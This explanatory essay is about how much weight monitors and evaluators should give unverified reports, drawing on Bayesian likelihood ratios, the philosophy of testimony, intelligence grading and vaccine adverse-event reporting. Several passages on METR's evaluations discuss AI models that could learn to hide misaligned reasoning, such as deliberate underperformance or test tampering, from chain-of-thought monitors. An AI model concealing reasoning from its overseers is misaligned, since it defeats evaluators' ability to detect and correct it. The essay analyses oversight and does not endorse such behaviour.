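# How much weight unverified reports deserve in third-party monitoring and evaluation

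## What an unverified report is and what it means to weigh one

Bodies that oversee the conduct of others depend heavily on what people tell them. A financial regulator hears from bank staff, a health inspectorate from nurses and patients, and a human rights mission from witnesses. Any organisation that collects such accounts and decides what to conclude or do about them is a monitoring body, or monitor. In artificial intelligence, evaluators have a similar role. They are outside parties that assess a developer's systems or practices, and much of what they know about those systems comes from the developer. Monitors and evaluators both receive statements they cannot check and must decide how much weight to give them. People working in probability theory, the philosophy of testimony, drug safety, human rights fact-finding and financial audit have studied this problem, mostly separately.

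The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) accepts anonymous reports from whistleblowers. It reviewed 1,375 whistleblower reports in the year to March 2026, and 68% of the senders left contact details, according to its *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* (2026). The FCA could not contact the remaining senders, about 440 of them. Suppose one of them writes that a director told the firm's advisers, in a meeting without minutes, to push older clients towards the product with the highest fees. The FCA can demand documents from the firm, but none of them records the meeting, and it cannot ask the sender who else was there.

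METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, faced a comparable difficulty in November 2025 when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI. Such models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is cheating or underperforming on purpose. The chain of thought is much less useful if training has taught the model to keep those signs out of it. OpenAI told METR that there had been no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR published a summary of this and other assurances, stated that it had not independently verified them, and assumed they were true for its assessment.

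### Report, verification, corroboration

A report is any statement of fact that a monitor or evaluator receives from someone else, such as a complaint, a tip, or a company's answer to a questionnaire. The report is distinct from the claim it contains. If someone writes to a regulator to say that a director gave an instruction, the regulator can be certain that the person made the claim but quite unsure whether it is true.

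Verification means checking a claim against evidence that does not depend on the word of the party who made it. If METR had gone through OpenAI's training code and seen for itself what the training rewarded, that would have been verification. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) centres its proposal for auditing the most capable AI systems on "rigorous third-party verification" of developers' safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels. Auditors at the lower levels rely more on what the company tells them, so their findings can rest partly on trust. Auditors can rule out materially significant deception only at the highest level.

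Corroboration is support for a report from another source, and it may fall short of verification. A second adviser who remembers the meeting corroborates the first. METR obtained a little corroboration in 2025, when it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's written answers to METR's questions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it had interviewed one by the time of publication and noticed no substantial inconsistency between the employee's account and the company's. The interview gives the company's account some support, but only from one person, who works for the company.

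"Unverified" describes only how far the receiver has got with checking a claim. People often write "unverifiable" when they mean only this, but that is a stronger claim and needs more support. A claim that one body cannot check may be easy for another to check. For example, OpenAI's own staff could presumably look up what METR had to accept from them. A claim that cannot be checked now may also become checkable later. Brundage and colleagues judge that the two highest of their assurance levels are not yet technically and organisationally feasible, and outline research that might make them so. A claim is unverifiable in the strict sense only when no evidence survives for anybody, as would be true of the claim about the meeting if no one who attended could ever speak about it.

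A disputed report is one that somebody contradicts. If the firm denies that the director gave any such instruction, the regulator has two unverified reports, the second from a party with a lot to lose. A report can also remain disputed after it is verified, since a firm may keep denying what the documents plainly show.

Whether a report is false depends on the facts, not on whether anyone has checked or denied it, and a false report need not be a lie. Anthropic first told METR that training pressure on its models' chain of thought had been negligible, then looked again when METR asked for details and found that it might not have been. Anthropic (2025) attributed this to "internal miscommunications". Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a later and clearer error, in which a technical fault exposed about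 8% of the chains of thought of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the reward function, the part of training that scores what a model produces. The fault also affected two other models, and nobody caught it for a long time. If someone at Anthropic had assured an evaluator during those months that no such exposure had happened, the assurance could have been sincere and still wrong.

### Why checking fails

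Anonymity is the most familiar obstacle. The inspector general of the Denali Commission, a US federal agency, warns in *File An Anonymous Complaint* that when complainants withhold their names, the office cannot obtain further testimony, documents or the identity of witnesses. Scotland's Independent National Whistleblowing Officer (INWO), who deals with concerns raised by health service staff, also says that anonymous reports may lack information an investigation needs, but still expects managers to record as much as they can and investigate appropriately.

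How much harder anonymity makes a report to check depends partly on the channel. The European Commission opened its *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* at the end of November 2025 (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026). The tool gives people with a professional connection to AI providers a secure inbox where they can answer follow-up questions without giving their names, so an investigator can at least ask where the documents are. The Commission's separate complaints channel requires a name and contact details so that its staff can assess complaints properly.

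Lack of access is a different problem, because the evaluator knows who made the claim but cannot examine the evidence behind it. Confidentiality can also keep evidence from the evaluator's readers. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. OpenAI shared some confidential information that bore on one of METR's forecasting assumptions, and this made METR more confident in the assumption. METR's readers cannot see that information, so for them METR's confidence is itself an unverified report, though one from a party with less at stake than OpenAI.

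A report may also go unverified because the evidence has been lost. Companies delete old logs on a schedule, offices move, and witnesses forget or die, and none of this has to involve bad faith.

Lack of time probably prevents more checks than any of these obstacles, though it gets less attention. METR's evaluation of the OpenAI model ran for two weeks. OpenAI answered the most critical questions on 10 November. On 12 November, METR learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. Complaint handlers are also short of time because they have so many allegations to check. The FCA's 1,375 reports contained 4,375 separate allegations.

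### Weight as a likelihood ratio

How much a report should change the beliefs of someone who cannot check it depends on how likely the report would be if its claim were true, compared with how likely it would be if the claim were false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio.

likelihood ratio = P(report | claim true) ÷ P(report | claim false)

The vertical bar means "given that". The second probability covers every way a false claim can reach the monitor, from malice to honest error, so the Anthropic mistakes are as relevant to it as lies would be.

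The ratio measures the weight of the report. To get from there to a view of the claim, one also needs a prior, the probability that the receiver gave the claim before the report came in. Bayes' rule, the theorem that connects the two, is simplest in odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, one chance for the claim against nine chances that it is false. The rule is then a single multiplication:

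odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Suppose the regulator, from its experience of similar firms, puts the chance that the director gave such an instruction at 10%, and that a report like this one is four times as likely to arrive if he did as if he did not. The report raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9. The probability is the chances in favour divided by the total, which is 4 ÷ 13, or about 31%.

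Counting firms gives the same result. Suppose there are 1,000 firms like this one. In 100 of them a director gave the instruction, and in 900 none did. If the regulator receives a report of this kind about 4% of the first group and 1% of the second, it has 4 well-founded reports and 9 unfounded ones, and 4 out of 13 is again 31%. Reports are rare in both groups, but this doesn't affect the answer, because only the 4 to 1 ratio between the two reporting rates matters, not how high they are.

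At 31%, the claim is still more likely false than true, but it is three times as probable as it was before the report. How much that matters depends on what the regulator has to decide. It would be a poor basis for a public finding that the director did it (getting from 10% to 95% would take a ratio of 171), but quite possibly a good reason to question the firm. The prior matters just as much. A report with the same ratio of 4 would raise a 1% claim to about 4% and a 50% claim to 80%.

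A report with a ratio of 1 has no weight, because it is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so it leaves the odds unchanged. The firm's denial may have a ratio close to 1. If the firm would deny every complaint, founded or not, the regulator learns almost nothing from this denial. A report with a ratio below 1 counts against the claim.

Evidence that an evaluator has examined firsthand can also have a ratio of about 1. METR's team and an automated monitor reviewed 81 transcripts of the OpenAI model's visible reasoning and found no indication that it had considered underperforming on purpose or tampering with the tests. METR cautioned that it might not find direct evidence even if this were happening. Those clean transcripts would not help confirm what OpenAI had told METR about training, because a model that had learned to hide its misaligned reasoning would produce clean transcripts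 at least as often as one that had not. On the question of training, OpenAI's unchecked word may well be better evidence, provided that OpenAI would have been less likely to give it if it were untrue.

The label "unverified" cannot by itself bring a report's likelihood ratio down to 1. The ratio compares how likely the source would be to make the report if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. The label records only that the receiver has not checked the report, perhaps for lack of time. The ratio is 1 only if the source would be equally likely to make the report either way. Some sources are like that, such as a campaigner who sends the same letter about every firm in the sector, or a company that ticks "confirmed" on every questionnaire. But a monitor needs reasons to conclude this about a source, and one that discards a report only because nobody has checked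 it has no such reasons.

A completed check that found nothing is different, because it is new evidence with its own likelihood ratio. If a search of the firm's emails found no trace of the instruction, and would very probably have found one had the instruction been given, the odds should fall. If a fire destroyed the emails, and the fire had nothing to do with whether the instruction was given, the odds should stay at 4 to 9.

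The opposite mistake is to treat the report as settled, which means giving it an infinite likelihood ratio, as though the source could never make such a claim falsely. METR's assumption that OpenAI's statements were true resembles this mistake but is milder, because METR concluded only that risk from the model is low if the statements are true. Readers who doubt the statements should be correspondingly less sure that the risk is low.

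The FCA's figures suggest that it takes the middle course. Of the 1,252 cases the FCA closed in the year, 42% led to direct action and another 53% informed its wider work without action on the specific report. Even when a report contains too little to act on, the regulator uses it to build up its picture of a firm or market. The figures combine named and anonymous reports, so readers cannot tell from them what happened to the anonymous ones. The 42% is also not the share of reports that proved true, because "direct action" includes asking the firm for information.

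The ratio of 4 is only an illustration, and in most real cases the ratio is a judgement. Two sensible investigators who start from the same prior of 10% might settle on ratios of 2 and 10, and would then end at 18% and 53%. The arithmetic can't resolve that difference, but it shows that they disagree about how easily this report could have arrived if the claim were false, which they can investigate further.

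A monitor or evaluator then has three questions to answer. The first is how much one report is worth, given who might have sent it and why. The second is how much agreement between reports adds. The likelihood ratios of several reports can be multiplied only if the reports are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, one report makes another neither more nor less likely. Five people who agree may be repeating a single rumour. The third is how to treat claims from the party being assessed, which wants the evaluator to believe them whether or not they are true.

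## How much one report can show

The regulator in the earlier example gave the anonymous letter about the director a likelihood ratio of 4. Whether 4 is reasonable depends on who could have written the letter. An adviser who attended the meeting had the opportunity to know what the director said, unlike a colleague on another floor. The adviser also had to be competent enough to understand it (a new recruit might mistake a grumble about sales targets for an instruction) and honest in passing it on. Strength in one of these can't make up for a complete lack of another. A completely honest person with no way of knowing what the director said would be equally likely to write the letter whether or not the director gave the instruction, so the letter would have a ratio of 1.

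These qualities affect the ratio by changing how often true and false reports arrive. Suppose the reporting rates of 4% and 1% behind the regulator's ratio break down like this:

| How the letter comes about | Director gave the instruction | Director did not |
|---|---|---|
| The author attended and reports what they understood | 3% | 0.3% |
| The author heard about it from someone else, and admits this | 1% | 0.5% |
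| The author makes it up and claims to have attended | 0% | 0.2% |
| All letters | 4% | 1% |

If the author claims to have been in the room, the regulator can leave hearsay out of the calculation. The ratio is then 3% ÷ 0.5%, or 6, which raises the probability from the prior of 10% to 40%. If the author admits to only hearing about the instruction, the ratio is 2 and the probability is 18%.

Small changes in the rate of false reports make a big difference to the ratio. If more attendees were willing to write about real instructions, so that the 3% became 4%, the ratio for an attendee's letter would rise from 6 to 8. If instead advisers never misunderstood their directors, it would rise to 15. An investigator will therefore usually learn more by asking what else could have led to a letter than by asking whether its author seems decent. The same is true of statements from companies. The miscommunication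 that Anthropic blamed for its mistaken assurance to METR could have misled honest staff.

### Trust by default or trust that is earned

Regulators often know none of this about a complainant. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a listener in that position may believe a stranger, and what entitles the listener to do so. Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony* that most philosophers on both sides still regard testimony as an important source of knowledge, and that David Hume, whom one side claims as its founder, thought it necessary to human life.

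According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, followers of Hume hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think testimony reliable and must have no outstanding reason to doubt it. The positive reasons must not rest ultimately on testimony. Philosophers call this view reductionism because it reduces trust in testimony to what the listener has perceived, remembered and inferred. Its main attraction is that it guards against gullibility. Without some such requirement, a reader could be justified in believing a random blogger just because nothing counted against the blog.

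Some reductionists look for evidence that people in general tell the truth. C. A. J. Coady, a leading critic, objected that nobody has checked enough of what other people say to establish that, and that anyone who tried would have to rely on further testimony. Other reductionists ask only for reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular subject, which are easier to find for a friend than for a stranger.

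Coady and other anti-reductionists hold that a listener may believe a speaker unless there is reason not to. The view goes back to Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, who thought that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, with some sense of when to be suspicious. For example, a traveller who asks a stranger for directions seems entitled to follow them. Critics reply with cases like one by Jennifer Lackey, in which aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, that describes tigers eating the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the notebook, but it would be odd to believe it.

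A strict reductionist would say that a letter from an unknown complainant does not by itself justify belief, because the monitor knows nothing about its author. But reductionists have a more useful answer in Tim Kenyon's argument that a listener who knows little about a speaker can still draw on the context. A regulator usually has plenty of context. It may know how often similar letters have proved right, and whether an outsider could have known what this one contains. A regulator can also check a good sample of complaints about sales practices, something Coady said nobody could do for testimony in general. The sample may mislead, though, because the complaints a regulator manages to check may differ from those it cannot.

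Anti-reductionists would let the regulator believe the letter until something counted against it. Some, including Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, add that the listener must watch for reasons to doubt, which a regulator would do anyway. This default stops helping when the firm denies the allegation, because the firm is a speaker too. Its denial deserves the same initial trust, and each statement becomes a reason to doubt the other. The comparison with the passer-by is also weaker than it looks, because a passer-by rarely gains anything by sending a traveller the wrong way, and the traveller will find out within a few streets.

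The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes hybrid theories, under which the listener needs only modest reasons for trust as long as the speaker is in fact reliable. A historian could later use such a theory to judge whether the regulator was justified. The theory is less useful to the regulator at the time, because the regulator doesn't know whether the speaker is reliable.

For monitors, reductionism with Kenyon's addition seems the better guide, since it directs them towards evidence they can collect. But both camps are mainly concerned with whether a listener may believe a claim outright, and a regulator who gives the claim a 31% probability can count the letter as evidence without believing it. The difference between the camps is then where they start. A reductionist would start near a ratio of 1 and look for reasons to raise it, while an anti-reductionist would start higher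 and look for reasons to lower it. With enough information about how such letters arise, they should reach similar ratios.

### When the claim is improbable

Hume's best-known argument about testimony concerns miracles, but it applies to any claim that is very unlikely before anyone reports it. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (available from Hume Texts Online), he starts from the principle that a wise person proportions belief to the evidence. When a witness reports a miracle, Hume compares how unlikely the event is with how unlikely it is that the witness is lying or mistaken, and rejects whichever would be "the greater miracle". Testimony therefore deserves belief only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event. Hume adds that no miracle has ever had evidence that good.

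The regulator's comparison of 4 well-founded letters with 9 unfounded ones can also be put in terms of probability. Once reported, a claim is more likely true than false only if true reports of it would outnumber false ones. If a claim has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, a report brings it to even odds only if the report is about 10,000 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, and few witnesses are that reliable.

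Richard Price, who edited Thomas Bayes's essay on probability, replied to Hume in *Four Dissertations* (1767) that people often believe reports of very improbable events, and are right to do so. Any particular lottery result is very unlikely, yet a report from an ordinary witness or newspaper is enough to convince us of it.

Suppose a lottery has 10,000 tickets, and a newspaper prints the correct winning number two times out of three. When it makes a mistake, it is equally likely to print any of the other numbers. One morning it prints 4,217. Before the report, the odds that this ticket had won were 1 to 9,999. If 4,217 won, the chance of the paper printing it was 2/3. If another ticket won, the paper had to make a mistake and pick 4,217 from the 9,999 wrong numbers, so the chance was 1/3 ÷ 9,999. The likelihood ratio is therefore 19,998, which raises the odds to 2 to 1, or a probability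 of 2/3. The report is as credible as the newspaper usually is, even though 4,217 had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning.

Now suppose the editor owns ticket 4,217 and, one time in three, ignores the draw and prints his own number. If 4,217 won, the paper was certain to print it. If another ticket won, the paper had a 1/3 chance of printing 4,217 anyway, so the ratio is only 3. When the paper reports that 4,217 won, the chance that it did is about 1 in 3,300. The paper is right about as often as before, but all its mistakes are now reports that 4,217 won.

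Price was right that an improbable result does not by itself discredit a report. In a lottery, some ticket has to win, and a false report would have to pick one of the others. But Hume's comparison still holds, and it matters when the alternative is that nothing of the kind happened, as is usually the case with a complaint. Suppose the complainant adds that the director promised a bonus of exactly £4,217. The exact figure is unlikely, but someone inventing the story would have been unlikely to choose it too, so the two improbabilities roughly cancel. The monitor still has to compare how often directors offer such bonuses with how often people make them up or misunderstand. A monitor should therefore be cautious about allegations of a rare kind, but has no reason to give a report less weight because its details are unusual.

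### Grading the source and the content

Intelligence services have tried to standardise such judgements since the Second World War, when British naval intelligence introduced the Admiralty code. An officer gives each report a letter rating its source and a number rating its content. The table summarises the NATO definitions of January 2003, as Valentina Dragos posted them on a research forum.

| Source | Meaning | Content | Meaning |
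|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: tried and trusted | 1 | Confirmed by a different source |
| B | Usually reliable: successful before, with some doubt in the particular case | 2 | Probably true: earlier reports support it, but may not be independent |
| C | Fairly reliable: occasionally used before | 3 | Possibly true: fits the target's known behaviour |
| D | Not usually reliable: more often unreliable than not | 4 | Doubtful: tends to conflict with that behaviour |
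| E | Unreliable: unworthy of any confidence | 5 | Improbable: contradicts earlier information or conflicts markedly with known behaviour |
| F | Cannot be judged: not used before | 6 | Cannot be judged: nothing to compare it with |

NATO requires officers to grade source and content separately. An improbable report from a usually reliable source would be a B5. F and 6 mean that the officer has no basis for a judgement, so they are not the lowest grades. An unknown complainant writing for the first time would be an F, while a proven fabricator would be an E.

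In practice, officers seldom rate reliability and accuracy separately. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes a US Army field exercise that Baker, McKendry and Mace studied in 1968. Fewer than half of the reports carried ratings. Of the rated reports, 87% had matching grades, such as A1, B2 or C3, and 74% were graded B2, so readers could learn very little from that grade.

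Samet tested how 37 army captains near the end of an intelligence course interpreted the grades, and repeated the main tests two weeks later. In one test, he gave them a report's source grade and asked how likely the report was to carry each content grade. He then gave them a content grade and asked about the source grade. Ten of the captains answered as though the two grades were unrelated. The other 27 expected the grades to go together, so that a report from a C source would most often be graded 3 for content.

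Those 27 were not necessarily misusing the code. If a source has usually been right, its next report is more likely to be true, which is why officers keep a record. An officer can assess the source and the content separately and still expect the two ratings to agree. But if the officer marks the content "probably true" because the source is good, a reader may count the source's record a second time. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 25% and the source's record triples its odds. Counting the record once raises the probability to 50%, and counting it twice raises it to 75%. When Samet asked the captains whether they could make the two judgements independently, 24 said no.

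The captains also gave content much more weight than source. Samet showed them 100 pairs of conflicting reports, where one had the better source and the other the better content grade, and asked which was more likely to be true. They chose the report with the better content grade 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. On average, they gave an improbable report from a completely reliable source about a 38% chance of being true, and a confirmed report from an unreliable source about 75%. This is partly reasonable, because once other sources have confirmed a report, its credibility no longer depends much on who sent it. Later experiments have mostly found that Canadian and British analysts weight the two grades about equally, so Samet's method may partly explain the preference.

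The results for F, the grade for a source whose reliability cannot be judged, are more worrying for anyone who handles anonymous complaints. On average, the 27 captains who linked the scales treated F as though it came below E. They thought information from an F source was more than twice as likely to be graded "improbable" (21%) as "confirmed" (9%). The captains may have believed that new sources tend to send worse information, but they had no track record to go on and seem to have treated the lack of one as a bad sign.

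The officers also disagreed widely about the numbers. One captain thought a report from a "fairly reliable" source was true 40% of the time, while another put it at 80%. Samet suggested replacing the code with a single probability that a report is true, based on everything known about it, including its source. This would remove the vagueness, but a reader who later learned something new about the source could not tell how much to change the probability. Recording a prior and a likelihood ratio separately would avoid both problems.

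### Demeanour, detail and consistency

Interviewers often try to judge a person's honesty from the person's manner. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of experiments in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without special training or equipment. The participants were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly identified 61% of the true statements and 47% of the lies.

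An honest person convinces the interviewer 61% of the time and a liar 53% of the time, so a convincing interview has a likelihood ratio of 1.15, which is very weak evidence. If the letter's author was convincing in an interview, the probability that the director gave the instruction would rise from 31% to 34%. If the interviewer thought the author was lying, it would fall to 27%. These figures assume that every false letter is a lie. People who are honestly mistaken also look sincere, so demeanour is even less useful as a guide to the facts than the figures suggest.

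Most of the lies in such experiments had little at stake, and an investigator with time and documents may well do better than the average participant, though probably because of the documents. Bond and DePaulo also found that people look more deceptive when they are strongly motivated to be believed, so a frightened complainant who is telling the truth may appear to be lying. A regulator that receives an anonymous letter loses the chance to ask questions, but seeing the writer's face would have helped very little.

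Some philosophers use the evidence on lie detection against reductionism, the theory that we need good reasons to trust what we are told. They argue that if listeners are so bad at spotting falsehood, the theory would leave us with far less justified belief than we think we have. Others, such as Dan Sperber, dispute the psychology. In any case, a monitor can have reasons for trust that don't come from watching the speaker.

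A report can gain weight from details the monitor can check. Suppose an adviser's letter tells a regulator what a director said at a meeting. It gives the room, the date and the names of the six people present, and the firm's calendar agrees. The regulator has verified that the adviser knew about the meeting, which makes it less likely that the letter is based on rumour. It hasn't verified that the director said what the letter claims, because an adviser with a grudge would know who was in the room as well as an honest one. Vivid details that nobody can check add much less, because someone inventing a story can easily make them up.

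Investigators also look for consistency, assuming that people who tell the truth will tell the same story twice. Jane Herlihy, Peter Scragg and Stuart Turner tested this in *Discrepancies in Autobiographical Memories* (2002). They asked about 40 Kosovan and Bosnian refugees in Britain to describe one traumatic and one non-traumatic event, then interviewed them again weeks or months later. The refugees already had permission to stay, so they had no asylum claim to win by changing their stories. Discrepancies between the two accounts were still common, more so in peripheral details than in central ones. Among refugees with severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress, discrepancies increased with the time between interviews.

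This is strong evidence against treating any contradiction as a sign of lying, especially after a long delay. But the researchers had no comparison group of people who had made up their stories, so their results give only half of a likelihood ratio, which is that discrepancies are common in accounts that are probably true. A discrepancy still counts against an account if liars contradict themselves much more often than truthful people, but it counts slightly in favour if liars rehearse and contradict themselves less often. DePaulo and colleagues found some support for the second possibility in an earlier review, *Cues to Deception* (2003), where liars' stories contained fewer ordinary imperfections, such as spontaneous corrections and admissions of having forgotten something.

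A consistent account makes it less likely that the person improvised the story on the spot or that the first interviewer wrote it down incorrectly. It does little to rule out a rehearsed lie, and almost nothing to rule out a sincere mistake, since someone who misheard the director in March will probably give the same wrong version in June. The second telling is also not a separate report. If the regulator multiplied the odds by 4 each time the adviser repeated the allegation, five interviews would raise the probability of the claim from 10% to near certainty, even though the repetitions added little evidence.

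The timing of an account can be more useful than repetition. Suppose the adviser wrote a dated note of the director's words on the day of the meeting, and the firm dismissed the adviser three months later. If the regulator can establish that the date is genuine, the adviser cannot have invented the allegation in revenge for the dismissal, though the adviser may still have misunderstood the director.

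### How much evidence there is

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes used "weight" to mean the amount of relevant evidence behind a claim's probability. This differs from both the probability itself and a likelihood ratio. More relevant evidence may raise the probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but in each case the conclusion has a more substantial basis.

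A regulator might have almost no evidence from either side. For example, it receives an unsigned one-line note accusing a firm's director, from a campaigner who accuses every director in the industry. The firm replies with a one-line denial, which it would have sent whether or not the accusation was true. Both statements have a likelihood ratio of about 1, so the probability of the claim stays at the prior of 10%, which comes entirely from the regulator's experience of other firms. People tend to call this one person's word against another's, as though that meant even odds.

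At a second firm, the regulator has interviewed every adviser who attended the meeting and read a year of emails. Some of the evidence suggests there was an instruction and some suggests there wasn't. On balance the probability is again 10%, but the Keynesian weight is far greater than at the first firm. If the regulator closed both files with the words "no sufficient evidence", it would hide the fact that it investigated the second firm thoroughly and found the allegation probably untrue, but learned almost nothing about the director at the first.

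The difference also affects what the regulator can expect from further work. A document with a ratio of 6 would raise the probability of either claim from 10% to 40%. But nobody has yet looked for such a document at the first firm, while the regulator has already checked most of the places where one might be at the second.

Keynesian weight also matters for likelihood ratios, because monitors have to estimate those ratios from experience. Suppose a regulator has checked two letters from a new hotline and found one well founded, and has checked 200 letters from an older hotline and found 100 well founded. Both hotlines have a record of 50%. If the next ten letters from each are all well founded, the new hotline's record rises to 92%, while the older one's rises only to 52%.

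## Who reports, who does not, and what a count of complaints shows

Suppose the regulator receives 12 well-founded complaints from advisers at one firm whose directors pressed them to mis-sell, and 3 from advisers at another. The first firm employs 2,000 advisers, and its directors pressed 1% of them. Of those 20 people, 60% complained, because the firm advertises the regulator's hotline. The second firm employs 500 advisers, and its directors pressed 6% of them. Of those 30 people, only 10% complained, because staff who complain there tend to lose their jobs. Advisers at the second firm are six times as likely to be pressed to mis-sell, but the regulator receives a quarter as many complaints from them.

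The calculation behind both counts is the same:

well-founded reports = people exposed × share affected × share of those affected who report

The regulator wants to know the share of people affected, but it sees only the total number of complaints, including any unfounded ones. A pollster can estimate a country's views from 1,000 people because the pollster chose them by a known method. People who complain choose themselves, so collecting more complaints doesn't make them representative. Drug and vaccine safety officials have the most experience working with this kind of data.

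### A system that accepts everything

The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects reports of health problems that follow vaccination. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) run it. Anyone can send a report, and healthcare providers must do so in some situations, according to CDC's *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*. According to its guide for data users, VAERS accepts every report without judging whether the vaccine caused the event, and encourages vaccine providers to report events even if they think the vaccine was not responsible.

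This is a sensible rule for a system that looks for unknown side effects. The first doctor to see one cannot tell it from a coincidence, and would probably not report it if VAERS asked for proof. But a report supports much less than readers tend to assume. According to the guide, it confirms only that the event occurred some time after the vaccination, but a report does not confirm even that. An anaesthetist, Jim Laidler, once reported that a vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. According to Wikipedia's article *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System*, the report went into the database before a VAERS representative contacted him.

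### The reports that never arrive

Most people who could report a harmful reaction to a drug do not. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, collected 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for such reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had not reached it, and the middle half of the results ranged from 82% to 98%.

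Multiplying the number of reports to correct for this is unreliable for a new drug, because the reports themselves don't show what share of reactions doctors reported. If doctors report 6% of reactions, each report represents about 17 of them. At one end of that middle range, each report would represent 5 or 6 reactions, and at the other end it would represent 50.

Serious reactions are reported somewhat more often, but Hazell and Shakir still found a median under-reporting rate of 85% in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, of which only 4% were reported to the national monitoring programme.

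Under-reporting is not uniform, which makes it more damaging to comparisons. Miller, McNeil and colleagues, in *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (2020), compared VAERS with rates from healthcare organisations whose electronic records link vaccinations to later illness. They estimated that VAERS had received reports of 13% of cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, after seasonal flu vaccine, but 76% after the 2009 swine flu vaccine. With a difference that large, one of two equally risky vaccines would have almost six times as many reports per dose as the other. Miller and colleagues suggest that officials' efforts to promote reporting during the pandemic may explain the higher figure.

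The same paper compares military and civilian men aged 17 to 44 who received the swine flu vaccine. VAERS had 3.35 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, per million in the armed forces and 0.93 per million among civilians. Military reporting policy may explain the difference, but the two groups had only 5 and 8 reports, so chance could have contributed.

People also consider how reporting might harm them. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a paper on aviation safety data, cites interviews with pilots in Greece who gave fear of blame, stigma and damage to their careers as reasons not to report. These pressures differ between employers, so an airline may have the fewest reports because its pilots are the most afraid to file them.

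### Publicity and duplicates

Publicity, by contrast, can raise the count. CDC lists "stimulated reporting", in which attention to a problem leads more people to report it, among the limitations of VAERS. Aviation shows the same pattern. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites a study of US commercial flights in which accidents helped to predict later voluntary reports. When reports rise after a crash, there may be more hazards, or pilots may be more worried and report more of the hazards that already existed.

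Payment could have a similar effect. In October 2026 the US health department announced a proposal to reimburse doctors for reporting suspected injuries to VAERS, according to The Straits Times' *US Health Secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*. The final rule takes effect in January 2027 and pays Medicare providers for evaluating and treating suspected reactions. The campaigning outlet The Defender noted in *'Seismic Shift'* that the rule leaves unclear whether they can also bill for the time spent on a report. Either way, doctors will have more reason to look for such reactions, so a rise in reports during 2027 would be weak evidence that injuries had risen.

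Even a change in how officials publish the data can look like a change in the world. Until May 2025, the public VAERS files held only the first report for each patient, vaccine and dose. They now include later reports about the same event, which may come from the patient, a relative and a doctor. The files grew without anybody having fallen ill, and anyone who counts rows will count some patients more than once. (Reports that people coordinate or invent can also inflate a count.)

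### Comparing reports with other reports

Analysts who don't know how many people took a drug can still ask whether an event takes up an unusually large share of the reports about it. This is disproportionality analysis. Suppose a database holds 200 reports about one product and 5,000 about all others:

| | Reports that name the event | Reports that do not | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| This product | 30 | 170 | 200 |
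| All other products | 100 | 4,900 | 5,000 |

The event appears in 30 of the 200 reports on this product (15%) and in 100 of the 5,000 reports on other products (2%). Dividing 15% by 2% gives a proportional reporting ratio of 7.5. If the event were as common in this product's reports as in the others, about 4 of the 200 would mention it, so 30 is very unlikely to be luck. Ratios based on few reports are less trustworthy. A product with only five reports, one of which mentions the event, has a ratio of 10, and a big database contains many pairs of products and events where this can happen by chance.

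General under-reporting has little effect on the ratio. If doctors became twice as willing to report everything about this product, the first row would read 60 out of 400 and the ratio would still be 7.5. The ratio is less reliable when people become more willing to report a particular event after a particular product. During the 2009 pandemic, CDC worked with the American Academy of Neurology to encourage reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome. A campaign like that could raise the ratio for the syndrome and the pandemic vaccine even if the vaccine were harmless.

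The ratio also depends on reports unrelated to the event. If 400 more people report a sore arm after using this product, the event's share falls to 30 out of 600 and the ratio to 2.5, although the product is no safer. Or suppose that 80 of the 100 reports in the second row concern a single older drug that is already known to cause the event and accounts for 500 of the 5,000 reports. Without that drug, which had been masking the signal, the comparison share is 20 out of 4,500 and the ratio rises to about 34.

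Users of a product may also differ from other people. Infants are at greatest risk of sudden infant death syndrome at about the ages when they receive many of their vaccines. An analyst who compared an infant vaccine with vaccines for all ages would expect a high ratio for these deaths because of age alone, so the analyst should compare it with other infant vaccines.

A ratio of 7.5 therefore means that the event is over-represented among the reports on this product, which is a good reason to investigate. It can't show that the product causes the event, or how many users will suffer it. It also isn't a likelihood ratio, although it looks like one, because it doesn't compare products that cause the event with products that don't.

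### RotaShield

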